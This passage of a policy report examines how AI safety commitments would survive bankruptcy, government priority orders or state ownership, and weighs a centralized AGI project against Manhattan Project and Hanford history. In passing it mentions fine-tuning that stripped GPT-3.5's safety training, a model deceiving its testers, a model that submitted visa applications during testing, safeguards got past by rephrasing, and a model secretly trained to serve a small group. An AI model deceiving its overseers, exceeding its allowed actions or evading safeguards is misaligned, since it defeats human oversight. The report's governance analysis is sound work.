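A buyer who gets the weights in a bankruptcy sale doesn't have to follow the seller's safety policy unless the sale contract requires it. The trust would still elect most of the old company's board, but that company might own little more than the money from the sale. In a reorganization, the creditors could cancel the trust's share along with all the others and adopt a new charter. The company could also cancel its agreement with METR. METR might then have a claim for damages, but damages wouldn't restore its staff's access to the company.

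Much would depend on the buyer. Google has its own safety framework and has signed the Accord. Amazon and Microsoft have frameworks but haven't signed it. A new investment company like the one that bought Character.AI's platform might have neither, and no staff who know how to test a frontier model.

SB 53 might not cover such a buyer. It applies to companies that have trained a frontier model or started training one, so an investor that bought Claude and only ran it could argue that it hadn't trained anything. That argument would be weaker if the investor modified Claude. European law would probably apply to a buyer that sold the model in Europe under its own name.

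Claude would still refuse some requests under a new owner, because that protection is part of the model's weights. But the owner could retrain the model. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples and less than 20 cents of computing. Newer models may be harder to change, but someone who holds the weights has far more freedom to try than those researchers had.

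### If the government issues a priority order

A priority order leaves the company's owners, staff and policies in place. Anthropic could still test its models with computing power the Pentagon hadn't claimed, though paying customers and research teams would also compete for it.

If Anthropic skipped a test required by its California framework because the Army needed a model within a week, the Defense Production Act's liability protection would give it a good argument against paying a fine. The protection wouldn't excuse it from reporting an accident to California if it could do so and still fill the order. California's SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

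The EU exemption would cover a version of Claude that only the military used, but Anthropic would still have EU duties for the version it sold to a bank in Frankfurt.

Secrecy might harm these commitments more than any conflict of laws. The Responsible Scaling Policy lets Anthropic remove information from a public Risk Report to comply with national security restrictions. When a report on a highly capable model omits too much for an outsider to judge the risk, Anthropic must get an outside review, but the reviewers can't publish secrets either. If the government classified the work, METR's staff might need security clearances to see it.

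The government was already keeping part of its oversight secret in peacetime. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework that officials use to review frontier models before release.

### If the state becomes the owner

The effect of government ownership would depend on its form. General Motors still had to obey state law when the Treasury held most of its shares, and an AI company in the same position probably would too. It would keep its safety framework unless the new directors changed it.

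Moving the weights into a government laboratory would have a much larger effect. States can't regulate the federal government's own operations unless Congress clearly allows it. In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), the Supreme Court said this rule also covers a federally owned plant run by a private contractor. California and New York would therefore probably be unable to regulate the laboratory, even if Anthropic's old staff still ran it.

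The EU AI Act would exempt the laboratory's military work. If the US government also sold the model to European companies, the Act could apply to those sales, but the European Commission would have trouble collecting a fine from the United States.

Officials could copy Anthropic's safety policy and keep METR's staff, but nothing would require them to. The Accord wouldn't bind them, because the companies made its promises and the government didn't promise to audit itself.

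| Commitment | Money runs out | Bankruptcy sale | Priority order | State ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Remain, but the company can weaken them or stop funding the work | Buyer uses its own framework, if it has one | Remain where the order leaves room | Officials can keep or drop them |
| Anthropic's trust and public-benefit duty | Remain, though new investors may demand changes | Stay with the old company, or end in a reorganization | Remain, but can't override a valid order | Government can take the trust's share or take the models elsewhere |
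| OpenAI Foundation's control | Remains, under similar pressure | Likely to end, though state officials could object | Remains, but can't override a valid order | Government can take the power to appoint directors |
| Evaluators' access | Continues if the company cooperates | Company can cancel it; the buyer can offer a new agreement | Doubtful for classified work | Only if officials allow it |
| Limits on customers' uses | Likely to weaken if one customer pays most of the bills | Buyer can write new terms | Unsettled in law | Officials decide |
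| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Remain | Cover large developers, but perhaps not a buyer that only runs the model | Give way where they conflict with the order | Probably remain if the government only owns shares, but not in a federal laboratory |
| EU AI Act | Remains while the company sells in Europe | Probably covers a buyer that sells in Europe | Doesn't cover purely military use | Doesn't cover purely military use, and is hard to enforce otherwise |
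| White House Accord | Remains as a promise | Ends unless the buyer has signed it | Officials can stop enforcing it | Doesn't cover a government laboratory |

### Conditions on rescue money

A government that lent money to a failing AI company could require it to keep its safety and security staff, let METR keep evaluating its models, and get approval before selling the model weights. Officials could pay out the loan in monthly installments and stop if the company broke the terms. Loan conditions are probably the easiest way to preserve safety commitments in a financial shock, since they don't require a new regulator.

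Safety conditions attached to a rescue might not last longer than the money. In 2020 Congress helped airlines pay their workers on condition that the airlines furlough nobody before October. On October 1, American and United began furloughing about 32,000 people. An AI company required to keep its safety team for six months might likewise disband it once the six months were over.

A lender can also use loan conditions to make a company less cautious. If Anthropic had been bankrupt, the Pentagon could have offered it a loan in exchange for dropping its limits on autonomous weapons. Anthropic also has so much cash that it might not need a loan, so the conditions would apply mostly to financially weaker companies.

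### Plans for failure, like those of large banks

Since the 2008 financial crisis, American law has required the largest banks to plan how they could go bankrupt without bringing down the financial system. An AI company could prepare a similar plan. It would name the people who control access to the weights, set aside enough money to pay them for six months, and list the buyers able to protect the model. It could also give the evaluators a right to stay until the sale was complete.

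The money to pay security and safety staff would have to be out of the company's reach, perhaps in a separate trust, because managers trying to avoid bankruptcy would otherwise be tempted to spend it. Paying 200 staff $1 million a year each would cost $100 million for six months, about half a day's revenue for Anthropic. No law requires AI companies to set this money aside, but they could afford to start now.

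Banks' experience suggests that such plans often disappoint. In 2016 regulators rejected the plans of five of the eight largest American banks. Credit Suisse also had a plan, but when it was about to fail in March 2023, the Swiss authorities instead arranged its sale to UBS over a weekend. A plan written for a financial shock would be even less useful after a catastrophe that closed the court or killed half the people named in the plan.

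### Safety terms in emergency orders

The government could write safety requirements into a priority order. For instance, an order for a model to plan fuel deliveries could require the company to test the model first, keep records of its decisions, and let an evaluator with a security clearance inspect those records. Lawyers could draft standard terms in advance rather than in the first week of a war.

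But the officials who wanted the model quickly would also be the ones enforcing the terms. If testing took two weeks and a general wanted the model in three days, officials could waive the testing. If the order was classified, the public might never learn about the waiver. An inspector outside the Pentagon with the power to stop the work would help, but officials would probably resist giving anyone that power in wartime.

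### Duties in a federal statute

Congress could require anyone who runs a frontier model, including a buyer or a federal agency, to test it for safety, protect its weights and allow outside inspections. This would close the gaps in SB 53 and the Accord. The law could also let state officials or evaluators sue if the federal government broke the rules. This is the only one of the four approaches that could reliably apply to a government project, but Congress would have to pass the law before the emergency and could still change it during the emergency.

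Environmental law shows how this can work. For decades the government's nuclear weapons plants polluted their surroundings, and in 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that states couldn't fine federal agencies for past violations of hazardous-waste law. Congress changed the law within months to allow such fines.

But the president can exempt a federal site from hazardous-waste rules if the country's "paramount interest" requires it. After workers at a secret Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, sued over the burning of toxic waste, President Clinton exempted the base in 1995 from having to disclose information about the site. Later presidents renewed the exemption year after year. Congress would probably include a similar exemption in an AI law, and a president would be most likely to use it after a catastrophe.

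## Would a state-run project be more careful than the companies?

A state-run AGI project could be more careful than a company, because it wouldn't have to earn money or beat American competitors. But it might not be. The American nuclear weapons program had no competitors at home either, and it took serious risks with its own staff and people living nearby. After a catastrophe, a project's caution would depend heavily on whether officials believed an enemy was still building AI.

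### Why one project might go more slowly

Suppose three American labs are each about to release a very capable model. Tests at one lab show that its model deceives the people checking it, and fixing this will take six months. If the lab waits, the other two may take its customers. A government that ran the only American project could order the same delay without losing customers to anyone.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* argues that a key advantage of a government project is that it could set one set of "pause thresholds" and keep to them. Companies set their own, and a company may lower them when a less careful rival pulls ahead. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that companies must satisfy shareholders, have limited cash, and don't bear the full consequences if their models harm other people.

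Fewer projects also mean fewer chances of a disastrous mistake. If five labs each had a 2% chance of losing control of a model, and their mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be almost 10%. A single project would have to be nearly five times as dangerous as each lab to be worse overall. It might still be more dangerous than any one lab, because it would have all five labs' chips and could train larger models.

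A government could also make other developers pause, which a company can't do. It could forbid them to train new models, or it could seize the chips they would need, though it couldn't do this to developers in China.

Model weights would probably be safer too. The government can vet staff, post soldiers at the doors and keep the computers off the internet. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 was secure enough to keep out organized criminals, let alone a foreign government. But state security can fail. The Manhattan Project had guards, censors and background checks, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs still gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb.

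### Why Forethought leans against a single project

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research nonprofit Forethought, concludes that centralizing AGI development is probably bad overall because it would give a few people too much power. Forethought is very unsure about this, but thinks no one should be confident that centralizing would be good.

It argues that speeding up early could let the United States slow down later. If the United States is six months ahead of China and combining American chips makes that twelve, it can spend another six months on testing and still finish first. But China might combine its own chips in response, try harder to steal the weights, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A large government project could also become slow and bureaucratic. And if a president had persuaded Congress to fund the project by promising to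 beat China, it would be hard to ask for a pause later.

Competing labs also monitor one another. Their staff have the skill to notice if a rival has trained a model to secretly serve the rival's bosses, and good reason to report it. A single project would have few such outsiders. It would also have no commercial reason to sell its best models, so the rest of the country might have much weaker AI than the people running the project. In the worst case, a small group could use that advantage to seize power permanently. Congress could write rules against this, but Forethought doubts that rules alone would restrain a project that powerful.

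Forethought is undecided about whether a single project would be more secure. One project would be easier to guard than five, but it would also be a much better target. If it grew large enough, it could have more employees and buildings to protect than the five labs combined.

Forethought's conclusion depends on the assumptions that regulation can limit the worst racing between companies and that the government can protect several labs at once. Both require the government to have enough time and staff to regulate the companies well, which it might not have after an attack. The conclusion also depends on Forethought's estimate that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) is below 10%. Somebody who put that risk at 50% might accept a dangerous concentration of power in return for a better chance of stopping in time.

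Forethought thinks that doing either arrangement well matters more than the number of projects. In one design it likes, the government would train the most capable models and test their safety, and private companies would adapt slightly less capable ones and sell access to them. The companies could still check much of what the project was doing.

Several governments could instead run a project jointly. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores this option and, in one note, tentatively calls it feasible and desirable. Shared control would make it harder for one president to misuse the models, but the governments would have to agree on the terms, probably before a crisis.

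### Companies, one state or several allies

Belfield compared three ways to build advanced AI: private companies, a national project, and a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies. The table shows how he ranked them on seven criteria, with 1 as the best.

| The project should be | Companies | One state | US and allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate: people accept it as fair, and many share the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
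| Secure: thieves and spies can't get the model | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe: nobody deploys a model before rigorous tests | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial: it doesn't start a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful: it doesn't make war more likely | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse: its owners can't easily turn it on others | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible: it could actually happen | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A national project ranks above the companies on legitimacy, security and safety, and below them on the other four criteria. If all seven counted equally, the two would tie, but Belfield doesn't add up the ranks, and there's no reason to think feasibility matters exactly as much as safety. The ranks are also his own judgments, and he doesn't claim that they settle the debate.

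His main worry about a national project is how other countries would react. They might fear that its owner would use the AI against them, and so cut corners to catch up or threaten to attack. The allied partnership does better partly because several governments would have to agree before anyone could misuse the model. The partnership would also have a clearer lead over its enemies, so it would have less need to rush.

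Belfield assumes that AI will keep improving mainly through larger and more expensive training runs, and says that his proposals make much less sense if it doesn't. A war over Taiwan would undermine that assumption by cutting off new chips. It would also weaken the partnership, which he expects to draw on Taiwanese factories, South Korean and Japanese suppliers, and allied money. His ranking on feasibility might change the most. He puts companies first because they already have projects under way, but after a crash the government might be the only one able to pay for them.

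### What a careful government project would need

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* takes no position on whether the government should centralize AI. It assumes that AGI could be extremely dangerous and suggests ways to make a centralized project less dangerous if one happens, mostly by giving people ways to say no.

Under its plan, any member of the technical staff could stop a training run at once, as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. Longer stops would need approval from increasingly senior people. The project would also have to stop at set points, such as before training starts and before the staff use a new model in their own research. It could continue only if the staff convinced a supermajority of a board of technical experts that it was safe. Congress would make the board's decisions binding.

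The staff who estimated the risks would be separate from those who managed them. A third group would track China's progress, so that the people building AGI couldn't exaggerate the threat to justify going faster. This concern comes from the Manhattan Project, where several scientists later concluded that they had overestimated how close Germany and the Soviet Union were to a bomb. The project had accepted dangers that it might otherwise have avoided, including what it considered a tiny chance that the first test would ignite the atmosphere.

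The proposal also admits that nobody may yet be able to prove that a much more capable model is safe. If so, a project that followed the rules would have to stop, perhaps for a long time. A government might accept this in peacetime if it had a large lead. It's much harder to imagine a president accepting it a month after losing San Diego, and the board couldn't insist on stopping unless Congress had already given it that power.

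### Do governments obey safety rules?

The best statistical evidence comes from pollution and drinking water. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares public and private facilities that do the same work under the same federal laws. Its Clean Air Act data cover 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Its Safe Drinking Water Act data cover 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned about 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities.

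The researchers adjusted for differences such as facility size, local poverty and unemployment, past violations and the state where each facility operated. The public facilities still broke the rules more often:

- Public power plants and hospitals were about 9% more likely than private ones to be violating the Clean Air Act in a given year, and about 20% more likely to be on the government's list of high-priority violators.
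- Public water utilities had about 14% more health violations, such as too much of a contaminant in the water. They had 29% more monitoring violations, such as failing to test the water or report the results.
- When public power plants and hospitals broke the Clean Air Act, regulators were about 20% less likely to fine them.

In absolute terms, the 9% and 20% differences in air violations were each only about one percentage point, and the gap in health violations was about one extra violation a year for every 50 utilities. Regulators also seemed slightly less likely to take formal action against public water utilities, but that difference could have been due to chance. When Konisky and Teodoro looked at every large source of air pollution, including very different kinds of factories, the gap in compliance was no longer statistically significant.

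They think the difference comes from money and politics. A private power company can often pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, but a public one may have to ask politicians to raise rates or taxes. Fining a public utility also takes money from the people the regulator is trying to protect, and closing a water utility would leave them without water. Konisky told UPI (2015) that the results don't necessarily mean public bodies are more reckless, since public bodies often find it harder to pay for compliance.

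This weakens the argument that a state project would be safer because it needn't make a profit. It would still need a budget, and Congress might pay for a better model much more readily than for a year of testing. A federal AI project could also get the law changed. The federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority lost in court when the Endangered Species Act held up its Tellico Dam, but Congress then exempted the dam.

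Local governments owned more than 90% of the public facilities in the study, and a town water plant is very different from an AGI project. The few federal facilities also tended to have more violations than private ones, but the results are still better evidence about how regulators treat other parts of government than about how likely a federal laboratory is to lose control of a model.

### Deaths at Los Alamos

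The nuclear weapons program is a closer comparison, because it was federal, secret and dangerous. At Los Alamos, scientists measured how much plutonium would sustain a chain reaction by bringing pieces of it together by hand. On August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian was working alone at night, stacking metal blocks around a plutonium sphere, when a block slipped and started a chain reaction. He died of radiation sickness less than a month later.

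His colleagues kept doing such experiments by hand. In May 1946, Louis Slotin was lowering a metal shell over the same plutonium when it slipped and closed. According to the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident*, people nearby saw a blue light and felt a wave of heat before Slotin pulled the pieces apart. He died nine days later. The laboratory switched to remote control only after this accident.

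In a history that Schlesser reprinted in *Nuclear Criticality Safety*, the Los Alamos physicist Hugh Paxton blamed "wartime urgency" for the delay. But Daghlian's accident happened a week after Japan announced its surrender, and Slotin's happened nine months later, so the habit of rushing had continued after the war.

The program did learn from later accidents. American plants that processed uranium and plutonium had six accidental chain reactions between 1958 and 1964, and only one more in the rest of the century. The plants replaced some dangerous containers and hired specialists to prevent such accidents. An AGI project might not be able to learn this way, because one serious mistake could be irreversible.

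### Releases at Hanford

The Hanford plant in Washington State released about 740,000 curies of radioactive iodine, mostly between 1944 and 1951, according to ATSDR's *About Exposure to I-131*. CDC's *HTDS Guide* attributes Hanford's radioactive releases mainly to rising production and a lack of filters. In 1945 the plant released more than 45,000 curies of iodine a month. The plant later installed equipment to remove most of the iodine before it left the chimney.

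The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949. That December, the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons program, switched off some of this equipment to imitate a less careful Soviet plant. They wanted to learn how to detect Soviet plutonium production from the air. They also processed the fuel after only 16 days of cooling, instead of the usual 90 or more, which left much more radioactive iodine in it.

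Hanford's staff called the experiment the Green Run. According to GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), the official count was about 7,800 curies of iodine released, roughly twice what the staff had predicted. A later estimate was 11,000. The weather was poor, and winds carried the gas over towns. One official remembered that the commission hadn't wanted to go ahead and the Air Force had insisted. Another said that the commission's own contractors had approved the weather conditions. Iodine in the thyroids of some animals near the plant reached up to 80 times Hanford's limit. Nobody warned the public, and the test stayed secret for almost 40 years.

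The people in charge thought the test was safe, and it released only about 1% of the iodine that Hanford emitted from 1944 to 1949. The National Park Service (2023) says the test gave many people nearby long-term health problems. But a study ordered by Congress found no link between Hanford's iodine and thyroid disease, according to Gizmodo. The uncertain harm is less relevant to AI than the government's decision to relax the rules less than four months after a rival caught up. Hanford had become cleaner while the United States was the only country with the bomb, which fits Forethought's argument that a large lead makes caution easier. But better filters might have arrived anyway.

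The companies' record in 2026 isn't reassuring either. Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause, one of its models submitted visa applications during testing, and Amazon's researchers reportedly got past another model's safeguards by rephrasing a question. But the public learned about all three within the year.

### Who could tell the government to stop?

For almost 30 years, the Atomic Energy Commission built nuclear weapons, and for much of that time it also promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress broke it up in 1974 because it didn't trust one agency to do both civilian jobs. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission could refuse to license a reactor or order one to close. It now expects designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years.

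The weapons plants stayed outside its control. In 1988 Congress created a separate safety board for them, but it can only inspect the plants and make recommendations, which the Department of Energy must answer but can reject. An AGI project that officials regarded as a weapon would more likely get a board like this than a regulator that could shut it down. State regulators probably couldn't make up for this, since they have little power over a federal laboratory.

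### What a catastrophe would change

A country may not slow down just because it has no rival. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and Germany surrendered the following May. The Manhattan Project still kept going at full speed to finish a weapon that could be used against Japan. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project because the German threat had gone.

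Terrible losses don't always slow a country down either. The Soviet Union lost roughly 27 million people in the Second World War. Stalin still made building an atomic bomb a top priority in August 1945, and his scientists tested one four years later. Their plutonium plant dumped radioactive waste into a river that villagers drank from. Pakistan lost its eastern half, now Bangladesh, in December 1971, and its new leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, launched a nuclear weapons program within weeks.

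A defeated or threatened country might also see AI as its best chance of recovering or deterring the next attack. But it would need many chips, and might be unable to get them if Taiwan's factories were gone. It could still take risks with the models it had, such as putting them in charge of weapons before testing them properly.

The case for a state project is strongest in a severe pandemic with no war. Companies short of money might cut safety tests to stay open, and public funding would remove that pressure. Congress, the courts and the press would still be working, so they could watch the project and object. The pandemic would also disrupt research in other countries, so officials would have less reason to assume that a rival was about to overtake them. Even so, a loan with safety conditions might achieve much the same without putting all the models under one owner.

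A war over Taiwan would be different, even if it never reached the American mainland. The United States has several times as much AI computing as China, and China would lose access to many new chips. By Forethought's logic, a large lead would give American officials time to be careful. But they might not believe they had that time, because China would hide its progress and American intelligence agencies would be cautious about ruling out a breakthrough. Secrecy at home would also make it harder for anyone outside the project to challenge official estimates of China's progress.

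After partial destruction, only one American lab might still be working. Nationalizing it wouldn't reduce racing between American companies, because there would be no other company to race. The rivals who might have exposed its mistakes would also be gone, whoever owned it. Government control would still protect the lab better against spies, though a single site would be easy to bomb. Oversight would be weakest at this point, because Congress might be unable to meet and safety board members might be dead or unable to reach the site.

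In a general collapse, there would be hardly any frontier development, and so little racing to regulate. Somebody might still have a working data center and a copy of the weights, and could use the model to decide who got food or to plan an attack on a neighboring region. An engineer who noticed that the model's advice was wrong might be able to report it only to the commander following that advice.
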